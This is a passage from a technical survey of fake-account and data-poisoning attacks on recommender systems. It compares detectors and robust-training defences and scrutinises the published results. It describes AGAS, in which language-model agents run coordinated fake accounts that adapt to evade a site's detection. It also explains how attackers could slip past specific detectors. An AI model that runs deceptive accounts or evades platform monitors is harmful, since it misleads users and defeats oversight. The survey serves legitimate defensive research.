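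Influence is easier to use for attack than for detection, because an attacker only needs to know which users matter, while a defender has to distinguish a fake rating of 5 from an honest one with the same influence. Fang and colleagues score a group by adding up its members' individual influences. This underestimates the effect of coordinated ratings, but an attacker can tolerate the error as long as the ranking is roughly right.

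The attacker in these tests knew all the ratings and the model's settings. The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker had only some of the ratings. The attacker didn't need an explanation from the site in either case.

### Changing the explanation itself

Attackers can also manipulate the output of an explanation method. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who pays contributors for the training examples with the highest attribution scores for each test example. A dishonest contributor makes tiny changes to genuine data to get a larger share of the payments.

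Wang and colleagues tested two attacks on image classifiers and text generators. The Shadow Attack, which estimates the scores with stand-in models trained on similar data, inflated payments by between 200% and 456%. The Outlier Attack needs only the model's predictions and relies on the tendency of unusual examples to have more influence. It inflated payments by between 185% and 643%. The paper's abstract gives the Shadow Attack's minimum as a rise "by" 200%, but the introduction gives it as a rise "to" 200%, so a contributor who was due 1% of the payments might have received either 3% or only 2%.

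Neither test involved a recommender, but both attacks require a model that developers retrain regularly on mostly the same data, and Wang and colleagues list recommenders among such models. Eve would also want the opposite result, a low score that keeps her accounts off an investigator's list. Wang and colleagues didn't test that, but she may not need a special technique, because adding accounts already makes each fake rating look less influential. The Outlier Attack also suggests a source of false alarms, because if unusual data tends to score highly, the top of an investigator's list may include genuine users with odd tastes, such as Carla.

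Poisoning can change counterfactual explanations too. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that make decisions such as loan approvals. A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what would have to change to get approved, and the attacker tries to make that change larger.

Suppose a bank gives each applicant the same decision it gave the most similar past applicant. It rejected someone who earns $30,000 and accepted someone who earns $50,000, so the dividing line is at $40,000 and the rejected applicant needs to earn $10,000 more. An attacker adds one fake record of a rejected applicant who earns $40,000. The line moves to $45,000, and the applicant now needs $15,000 more. Artelt and colleagues prove that one record placed on the dividing line increases the required change in this way for any classifier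 of this kind, provided there is a single nearest point on the line. For other classifiers, they use counterfactual explanations to decide where to place the fake records, so the attacker exploits the explanations to distort them. They report that widely used counterfactual tools are vulnerable.

The new explanation in the bank example is still faithful, because the applicant would need to earn $45,000 under the poisoned model. Checking its faithfulness would not reveal the attack.

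Artelt and colleagues also describe earlier attacks that poison training data to change SHAP values. The method they discuss assumes that the attacker can alter potentially all of the training examples. Eve can only add accounts, so this method is weak evidence that she could hide an attribution shift.

### Newer attacks and the detectors they evade

Two recent attacks aim to make fake users hard to detect, and neither needs explanations. One is DLDA, which Qiao, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025). It generates fake users with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. They used seven scores to measure how normal the fake users looked in a small MovieLens dataset with 942 users. Fake users were 1% of the total, so the results depend on about nine accounts.

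DLDA's fakes looked more normal than those of CLeaR, an earlier attack, on six of the seven scores, but more normal than those of AUSH, another attack, on only two. Qiao and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates, so these results don't show how many fakes a site would catch.

The fakes were also more typical than genuine users. On one measure, their average distance from the centre of the user population was 1.13, compared with 1.63 for genuine users, and the variance of their distances was a twelfth as large. A group of new accounts all this close to average would be suspicious, but Qiao and colleagues didn't test a detector that looks for such groups.

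None of the seven scores explains a recommendation. The closest is "IF", which the main text describes as an Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, but the appendix describes as based on influence functions. Even if the appendix is right, the score only measures how typical a user looks and doesn't trace a recommendation to its source.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, use language-model agents to run a group of fake accounts. Their system, AGAS, changes the accounts' behaviour when the site seems to be discounting their ratings. Nguyen and colleagues tested it against five detectors on five datasets:

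- BaseDetect, which Williams and two colleagues published in 2007, uses statistics about individual profiles.
- PCASelectUsers uses the main patterns of variation in the ratings.
- DHAGCN uses the graph of users and items.
- GAGE and MD-CBA look for groups of accounts that act together.

The five detectors caught 26% to 35% of the AGAS accounts, compared with 57% to 92% of the accounts from three earlier attacks. Nguyen and colleagues don't describe any of the detectors as using explanations.

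The size of this drop should be interpreted with caution. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, BaseDetect detected 34.5% of the AGAS accounts, 36% of the accounts it flagged were fake, and its overall accuracy was 38.5%. These figures imply that nearly half the users in the test were fake and that BaseDetect flagged about 58% of the genuine ones, so it was more likely to flag a genuine user than a fake one. The same calculation for PoisonRec, one of the earlier attacks, implies that it flagged only about 5% of genuine users. Retraining the detector for each attack might explain the difference, but Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss it.

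The explanation methods in earlier sections might do better or worse than these detectors. Neither Qiao and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested SemanticShield, attribution shifts, item-vector shifts or influence rankings on their new attacks, though SemanticShield was tested on PoisonRec and CLeaR.

### Limiting what attackers can see

The simplest response is to keep diagnostic explanations internal. If Eve learned that three of her accounts caused most of her book's rise, she would know which ones to replace. Customers would lose little, because these reports concern other people's accounts and privacy is already a reason to withhold them. But secrecy wouldn't stop an attacker who computes influence on a copy of the ratings, as Fang and colleagues did, or AGAS, which gets its feedback from the recommendations shown to its own accounts.

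A site could also show explanations only to the account holder, which would remove the unrestricted access that H-CARS assumes. But an attacker who controlled 5% of the MovieLens users would have about 47 accounts and, at ten explanations a day each, could still collect about 14,000 explanations in a month. The site could also make its explanations vaguer, since "because you read fantasy" would reveal less than naming the two exact books.

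These limits are only proposals, and the H-CARS experiment didn't measure how much any of them would reduce the attack's success. Researchers could measure this by repeating the experiment with exact explanations for every user, exact explanations for the attacker's accounts only, vague explanations, and no explanations.

Withholding explanations can harm genuine users. An exact counterfactual could show Alice that one dinosaur book, bought as a present, is filling her page with dinosaur books, and she could remove it from her history. A vaguer explanation, such as "Because you read children's books", would help her less. Withholding a detector's reasons would also make it harder for Carla to appeal. Artelt and colleagues note that European data-protection and AI laws now include transparency requirements, so some operators may not be allowed to withhold all explanations.

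A reasonable compromise could be for detectors to give reasons only after they flag an account. Carla could still appeal, while Eve would lose an account for each reason she collected. But an attacker who can get accounts cheaply might accept those losses, and none of these studies tested this.

Secrecy also can't replace testing against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs fake profiles to pass it. AGAS reacts to signs of resistance from the site, but it doesn't use the five detectors' verdicts. A proper test of an explanation-based detector would let the attacker read its explanations and revise the profiles. Researchers would then need to measure the detection rate and also, as Fang and colleagues did, the target's hit ratio after removing the flagged accounts, because a profile that passes the detector may no longer promote the target.

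Attackers probably have to give up more to evade some methods than others. Eve could pass SemanticShield by choosing filler books that fit together, which might even help her reach fantasy readers. To pass an item-vector check, she has to shift her book's vector by a smaller amount or more slowly, which limits or delays the effect she wants.

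## Comparison with anomaly detection and robust training

A site can use anomaly detection or robust training against fake accounts without an explanation method. Anomaly detection flags profiles, ratings or items that differ statistically from the rest. Robust training leaves the fake data in the training set and tries to reduce its effect on the recommender. An explanation method is therefore worth using only if it adds something to these two defences.

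### PCA and near-identical profiles

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a large table of ratings as a few main patterns. Write each user's ratings as a list $x_u$ of differences from the items' averages, with a zero for every item the user hasn't rated. The first component is the direction along which users vary most:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1} \sum_u (x_u \cdot w)^2$$

Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variation, at right angles to the earlier ones.

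Suppose Eve adds 50 identical profiles. In each, her book contributes 4 to the squared length of $x_u$ and the filler books contribute 32, for a total of 36. Because all 50 profiles point the same way, they add 50 × 36 = 1,800 to the variation in that direction. If the strongest genuine pattern, such as liking or disliking fantasy, produces 1,000, the first component lies along the fakes' direction. Each fake scores 6 on it, while most genuine users score near zero.

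If Eve instead gives every account a different set of filler books, the accounts have only her book in common, and the most variation they can produce in any one direction is 50 × 4 + 32 = 232. Dozens of genuine tastes may each produce more than that, in which case a detector that keeps only the main components will miss the fake accounts.

PCA-VarSelect flags the users who contribute least to the main principal components, because random filler ratings correlate weakly with anyone's tastes. An attacker can evade detection by copying the tastes of a real group, and the method also tends to flag genuine users with unusual tastes. It was the weakest of the behavioural detectors that Li and colleagues compared with SemanticShield.

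*Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu et al., 2025) tested PCA against 12 recent attacks at an injection rate of 5%, removing the accounts PCA flagged and then training a recommender on the remaining data. On MovieLens 1M, this never reduced the target items' hit ratio by more than about a tenth.

### Adding timing and links between users

*MVCA* (2026), by researchers at Qingdao University of Technology, introduces a detector that combines three kinds of evidence about each user. One neural network looks for unusual combinations of ratings, another processes the ratings in the order the user entered them, and a third passes signals along the links between users and items. Cross-attention then adjusts the weight of the link evidence based on the timing evidence, and vice versa, so a burst of ratings can count for more if it comes from closely connected accounts. The final classifier learns from profiles labelled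 as genuine or fake.

The experiments used 1,120 MovieLens users and 2,000 Netflix users, with random, average and bandwagon attacks added at injection rates from 1% to 15%. On Netflix, the full detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93. The score fell to 0.82 without the links, 0.84 without the timing, 0.86 without cross-attention and 0.89 without the local rating patterns.

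The timing evidence may have been easier to use in this experiment than it would be on a real site. The paper explains how the researchers generated the fake ratings but not how they dated them. If the dates followed a simple pattern, the detector could have learned it.

In one MovieLens test, the detection rate was 94.5% and the false-alarm rate 3.8%. At those rates, if 1% of a site's users were fake, about one in five flagged users would be fake. Detection was hardest for average attacks and for attacks with short profiles at a 1% injection rate. The researchers also warn that the detector may confuse bandwagon attack accounts with genuine fans of best-sellers if the attacker spreads the ratings over a longer period and limits the number of popular items, but they give no detection rate for this slower attack.

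### Attacks with very few accounts

Feng, Yang and colleagues, in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, study "high-concealed" attacks, which use few accounts and imitate ordinary behaviour. Their detector, STOP, works in five steps:

1. It describes each user by activity, average rating, average ratings of popular and unpopular items, and distance from the usual ratings of each item.
2. It links users who have rated at least ten of the same items.
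3. It discards users whose rating habits have little in common with the majority's, such as new or niche users, and treats them as genuine.
4. It removes links that probably arose by coincidence, and separates lasting links from short-lived ones.
5. It measures each remaining user's distance $d$ from the centre of the population and flags anyone who is too far from it or too close to it.

The last step uses an inner radius and an outer radius:

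$$s = (d - r_{\max})(d - r_{\min})$$

STOP flags any user with a positive score. With radii of 0.5 and 2, a user at distance 1 scores -0.5 and passes. A user at 2.4 scores 0.76, and one at 0.3 scores 0.34, so STOP flags both. The inner radius makes sense against attacks like DLDA, whose fake users were more typical than real ones, although Feng and colleagues didn't test DLDA.

The third step probably protects Carla, whose poetry ratings have little in common with other people's. It also gives Eve a way to evade detection, since STOP never examines a fake account that looks like a niche reader's.

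Feng and colleagues tested seven attacks on two film datasets, MovieLens 1M and FilmTrust, and on data from the Chinese review site Douban. The table shows detection and false-alarm rates on MovieLens for AIA attacks on randomly chosen targets. AIA uses optimisation to compute its profiles.

| Detector | 0.35% injected | 1% injected | 1.65% injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BAG | 97.5% / 2.7% | 100% / 7.4% | 100% / 7.8% |
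| CoDetector | 100% / 0.6% | 87.1% / 1.2% | 23.3% / 1.5% |
| DegreeSAD | 12.5% / 0.3% | 19.3% / 0.8% | 32.8% / 1.2% |
| FAP | 70.0% / 0.7% | 34.9% / 0.6% | 26.2% / 0.5% |
| GAD | 100% / 3.3% | 100% / 1.7% | 97.8% / 2.2% |
| STOP | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99.8% / 0.1% |

Across the main tests, STOP's false-alarm rate never exceeded 1%, and its lowest detection rate was 71.3%, for about six AIA accounts promoting unpopular FilmTrust items. In another test, on Douban, it missed all six AIA accounts at an injection rate of 0.2%. When only three accounts were injected, it detected none of the AIA, CLeaR, bandwagon or random attackers.

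Feng and colleagues argue that attacks this small do little damage, but they measured the recommender's overall accuracy, which hardly changes even in successful attacks. Alohali's attack succeeded against SVD with a similar share of fake accounts. Counting how often the target appears in recommendations would be a better test of STOP's lower limit. Neither Feng and colleagues nor *MVCA* reports how often the target is recommended after flagged accounts are removed.

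STOP's results depend heavily on its settings. On MovieLens, it found every fake account with a threshold for coincidental links between 0.3 and 0.35, but none with a threshold above 0.55. Feng and colleagues could choose a good value because they knew which accounts were fake. They acknowledge that the screening step relies on knowledge of abnormal behaviour that may be unavailable for real data.

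Feng and colleagues then ran STOP on a million ratings from each of four sources: Amazon books, Amazon films, Dianping (restaurant reviews) and the shop JD. It flagged 10 or 11 users in each. They had ChatGPT judge the sentiment of these users' written reviews and compared it with their star ratings. One flagged reader gave full marks to 14 of 22 books, often with comments like "I like this book", and a low rating to one, with the comment "Wish for a better ending". They interpret this as a sign of manipulation, but many honest readers write the same way. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns can have innocent causes, and that a site should check its own logs before deciding.

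### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training tries to produce a recommender whose predictions stay accurate when its latent vectors change slightly. If $\Theta$ contains all the user and item vectors, the objective is

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\; L(\Theta + \Delta)$$

The inner problem is to find the change $\Delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that most increases the training error $L$. The outer problem is to adjust the vectors so that the error is small even after that change. In practice, the program approximates $\Delta$ with one step in the direction in which the error rises fastest, then updates the vectors and repeats. Many versions also include the error without $\Delta$ in the objective.

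In the earlier example, Alice's vector is (1.0, 0.5), the book's is (2.0, 1.0), and the prediction is 2.5. Suppose her actual rating is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The worst change moves the book's vector to about (1.82, 0.91), which lowers the prediction to 2.28 and raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.52. Training then adjusts the vectors to limit this loss, for example by keeping Alice's vector short.

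Eve's attack poses a different problem. It moved the book's vector more than five times as far as $\varepsilon$ allows. Her ratings also count toward the training error, so adversarial training also reduces the error on them, and may make the recommender fit them more reliably.

### Three recommenders that train one another

*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares adversarial training with a new method, Triple Cooperative Defense (TCD). TCD trains three recommenders on the same data. When two of them predict the same rounded rating for an item a user hasn't rated, the third adds that rating to its training data. For instance, if two models predict that Alice would give a book 2.8 and 3.3, the third trains as though she had given it a 3. MovieLens 1M has about 21 million user-item pairs without a rating, so these extra ratings can greatly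 outnumber the fake ones.

For example, the book with 20 honest ratings of 3 and five fake 5s has a mean of 3.4, which rounds to 3. If the models agree on a 3 for another 75 readers, the mean falls to 3.1, closer to the honest rating of 3. But with 40 fake 5s, the book's mean is 4.33, which rounds to 4. Another 75 ratings of 4 leave the mean at 4.15 because the added ratings are inflated too. TCD can therefore fail if an attack is strong enough to mislead two of the three models in the same way.

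Wang and colleagues added 3% fake users and promoted five items with fewer than five ratings each. Their own attack, GCoAttack, is adaptive because it trains its fake profiles against TCD. The attacker knows the type of recommender and 40% of the data. The table shows the target items' hit ratio in users' top 50 recommendations, as a percentage. AT stands for adversarial training.

| Attack | ML-100K, no defence | ML-100K, AT | ML-100K, TCD | ML-1M, no defence | ML-1M, AT | ML-1M, TCD |
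|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUSH | 28.2 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
| TNA | 41.5 | 51.5 | 0.2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 2.9 |
| DL | 83.0 | 88.6 | 0.3 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 14.4 |
| GCoAttack | 98.7 | 98.2 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 86.4 |

TCD worked well on FilmTrust, where it reduced GCoAttack's hit ratio from 72.6% to 3.6%. However, the adaptive attack largely succeeded on ML-1M, the larger of the two MovieLens datasets. When it promoted randomly chosen films instead of unpopular ones, its hit ratio was 37% with TCD and between 27% and 30% without it (the paper gives two figures). Wang and colleagues report that TCD reduces the effect of attacks by more than 80% on average, but that average does not show the failure on ML-1M.

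One possible cause is that they used only 20% of the extra ratings on ML-1M, to save time, but all of them on the smaller datasets. They found that more extra ratings generally gave better protection, so it would have been useful to test all of them against GCoAttack on ML-1M.

Adversarial training made ordinary recommendations much less accurate. Under an average attack on ML-1M, the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top 50 was 8.4% with no defence and 4.4% with adversarial training. With TCD it was 12.6%, higher than the 10.3% for an ordinary recommender without an attack. As with ConsisRec, some of the benefit must come from improving recommendations in general, but Wang and colleagues don't report TCD's accuracy on clean data. TCD also requires training three models, though the site needs only one of them to make recommendations.

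### Trust-GRS and data that is too easy to learn

Mu and colleagues use the training process to estimate which users are fake. They trained LightGCN on Douban data with nine attacks and found that its error fell faster on fake users than on genuine ones, probably because fake profiles resemble one another. The smallest errors are therefore suspicious here, whereas an operator looking for random mistakes in data would check the examples with the largest errors.

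When Mu and colleagues deleted up to 30% of the low-error data, the recommender still suggested the target items, and its accuracy fell by as much as 41%. Trust-GRS instead uses only the 0.5% of users with the lowest error after five passes through the data. In a test with the GOAT attack, all of these users were fake.

Trust-GRS then looks for items that many members of the group have in common. It scores the items with PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the group contains nine of Eve's accounts and one genuine reader. Eve's book appears nine times, one best-seller appears twice, and every other book appears once. If we use simple counts instead of PageRank, the rescaled scores are 1 for Eve's book, 0.125 for the best-seller and 0 for the rest. With Mu and colleagues' threshold of 0.6, only Eve's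 book counts as fake.

Each user's score is the average score of that user's items. Trust-GRS then retrains the recommender, weighting each neighbour's signal by 1 minus its score. Eve's book therefore passes no signal to the users linked to it. Some recommenders use contrastive learning, which compares two altered copies of the graph and can make attacks more effective. For these, Trust-GRS also increases the distance between likely genuine and likely fake data in the comparison.

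The printed formula reduces the weight of fake users much less than the weight of target items. If one of Eve's accounts rates her book and 99 filler books, its score is 0.01, so it keeps 99% of its weight. With five targets among 100 items, it would keep 95%. If the program follows the formula, Trust-GRS protects the recommender mainly by suppressing the target items.

Mu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on LightGCN with three datasets (MovieLens 1M, Douban and the review site Epinions), a 5% injection rate and five unpopular targets. The targets' hit ratio in the top 50 fell to zero in all 36 cases, and also for two strong attacks on four recommenders that use contrastive learning. The hit ratio had been zero before the attacks, so suppressing the targets completely gave a perfect result.

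Attacks on LightGCN without a defense look weak, with a hit ratio of about 0.002 in most cases. Under the usual definition, that is one user in 500. But Mu and colleagues may have measured the five targets' share of the 50 places in each list. That share cannot exceed 0.1, and every published value is below 0.1. A hit ratio of 0.002 would then mean about one target for every ten lists.

The main danger is that Trust-GRS may suppress a genuine item. Rescaling always gives the highest-scoring item a score of 1, even if nobody has attacked the site. Mu and colleagues report that Trust-GRS has little effect on accuracy with clean data, but losing one popular book would barely change an average over thousands, so they should also have reported how often it suppressed a genuine item. In poisoned data, lower thresholds also affected genuine items, and accuracy fell by up to 31% under the CLeaR attack.

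Mu and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker, but they suggest future work on attacks whose fake data behaves more like genuine data during training. Eve might do this by varying her filler books, as she would to evade PCA.

### Certified defences

A certified defence guarantees mathematically that no attack below a stated size can change a particular result. The guarantee covers every possible profile, so it also holds against an adaptive attacker. One way to get it is to train many recommenders on separate groups of users and combine their outputs by vote.

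Suppose a site with 6,040 users assigns each account to one of 100 groups by a fixed rule based on its account number. For each group, it trains one recommender on the group's ratings and Alice's own. Each recommender votes for ten books, and Alice sees the ten with the most votes. Eve's book has 12 votes, and the book in tenth place has 30.

Each fake account belongs to one group, so it can change only that group's votes. With $m$ accounts, Eve can raise her book to at most $12 + m$ votes and lower the tenth book to at least $30 - m$. Her book can't reach the list as long as

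$$12 + m < 30 - m$$

This guarantee holds for up to eight accounts, an injection rate of about 0.13%. With nine, the books could tie, so the guarantee no longer holds, although a real attack might still fail.

With 100 groups, the site cannot certify protection against 60 accounts, an injection rate of about 1%, because even a lead of 100 votes to none guarantees protection against only 49. The site could use 1,000 groups, but each recommender would then learn from only about six people besides Alice, so a stronger guarantee tends to reduce ordinary accuracy.

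A certificate can also help an investigator. Suppose Eve's book is already on Alice's list with 40 votes, and the best book outside the list has 12. By the same reasoning, removing any 13 accounts would leave the book on the list, so any counterfactual removal set of whole accounts must contain at least 14. This rules out a smaller attack as the sole cause of the recommendation, but it doesn't identify the accounts or show that they are fake.

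STOP, TCD, Trust-GRS and the MVCA detector have no such guarantee, and none of their papers includes a certified defence as a baseline. Their results apply to the attacks tested.

### The approaches side by side

The figures above aren't a reliable basis for ranking the methods. STOP, TCD and Trust-GRS were all tested on MovieLens 1M, but the injection rates were 0.35% to 1.65%, 3% and 5% respectively, and the researchers measured different outcomes. Each of the four papers compares its method with a few others, none of them explanation-based.

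In the table, "retraining" refers to the recommender, and not to a separate detector. The last row describes the voting example.

| Approach | What it flags | Labels or clean data | Retraining | False-alarm evidence | Adaptive attack tested | What an analyst learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution shift | An item or input | An attack-free period | Compares two versions | None for fake profiles | No | What now drives a prediction |
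| Item-vector shift | A block of ratings | 20–25 true ratings per cluster | No | Simulated genuine ratings | No | Each account's share of the shift |
| Influence and removal sets | Ratings | None | Approximated | None for fake profiles | No | Which ratings raised a prediction |
| ConsisRec | Nothing; lowers weights | None | Adds a reordering model | None | No | Which users are unstable |
| KDCFG | Groups | Labelled groups | No | Precision on review data | No | Which members to check first |
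| SemanticShield | Profiles | Labelled fakes | No | 0.07–0.51% | No | A written reason of unknown faithfulness |
| PCA-VarSelect | Profiles | None | No | 17–44% | No | Who fits the main patterns poorly |
| MVCA | Profiles | Labelled fakes | No | 3.8% in one test | No | A verdict |
| STOP | Profiles | Genuine profiles; known fakes for tuning | No | 0–1% | No | Who is too unusual or too typical |
| Adversarial training | Nothing | None | Yes | Not applicable | Not one designed for it | Nothing |
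| TCD | Nothing | None | Yes, three models | Not applicable | Yes; failed on ML-1M | Nothing |
| Trust-GRS | Items and users | None, but needs a threshold | Yes | No rate for honest items | No | A list of suspected targets |
| Certified voting | Nothing | None | Yes, many models | Not applicable | Guarantee covers any profile below the limit | The fewest accounts that could be responsible |

The methods that trace an effect to particular ratings have the weakest evidence on false alarms, while the detectors with measured false-alarm rates mostly flag suspected attacks without explaining why. This favours a detector or robust training for a site that has to choose one method. A site could also combine the methods, since they serve different purposes.

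### Combining them

Robust training could limit the damage while an attack is undetected. Anomaly detection could then narrow thousands of users to a short list, and explanations could help an analyst investigate the users on it. Researchers have tested some parts of this sequence.

| Combination | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Cheap screen, then a language-model audit | Yes, in SemanticShield |
| Detector, then training without the flagged accounts | Yes, by Fang and colleagues; the attack kept part of its effect |
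| Estimates of what is fake, used inside robust training | Yes, in Trust-GRS |
| Detector, then a comparison of reviews with ratings | Only as examples, in STOP; nobody knows which flagged users were fake |
| Robust training with attribution shifts or influence scores | Not in any of these studies |
| Detector, then tracing by influence or item-vector shift | Not in any of these studies |

The last combination looks the most useful to test next. Trust-GRS produces a list of suspected target items but does little to identify the accounts behind them. The item-vector update could be used to estimate how much each account that rated a suspected item contributed to its rise. An analyst or a language model could then read those accounts' profiles. If the rise came from hundreds of readers with long and varied histories, the analyst could restore the item's normal weight.

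A second check works best if it uses different evidence from the first. The *MVCA* detector may flag genuine fans of best-sellers because many of them rate the same items at the same time. A language-model auditor would probably classify most of these users as genuine, because each user's books reflect a consistent taste, but it might wrongly flag an account shared by a family.

Robust training can also hide evidence that an explanation method needs. In the TCD example with 75 extra ratings, removing Eve's five ratings lowers the book's mean by only 0.1, compared with 0.4 under ordinary training. An influence score or attribution shift computed on the protected model would also be smaller and might stay below an alarm threshold. To avoid this, the operator could keep using the protected model for recommendations and train an unprotected copy on the same data, so that analysts can investigate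 the full effect of the fake ratings.
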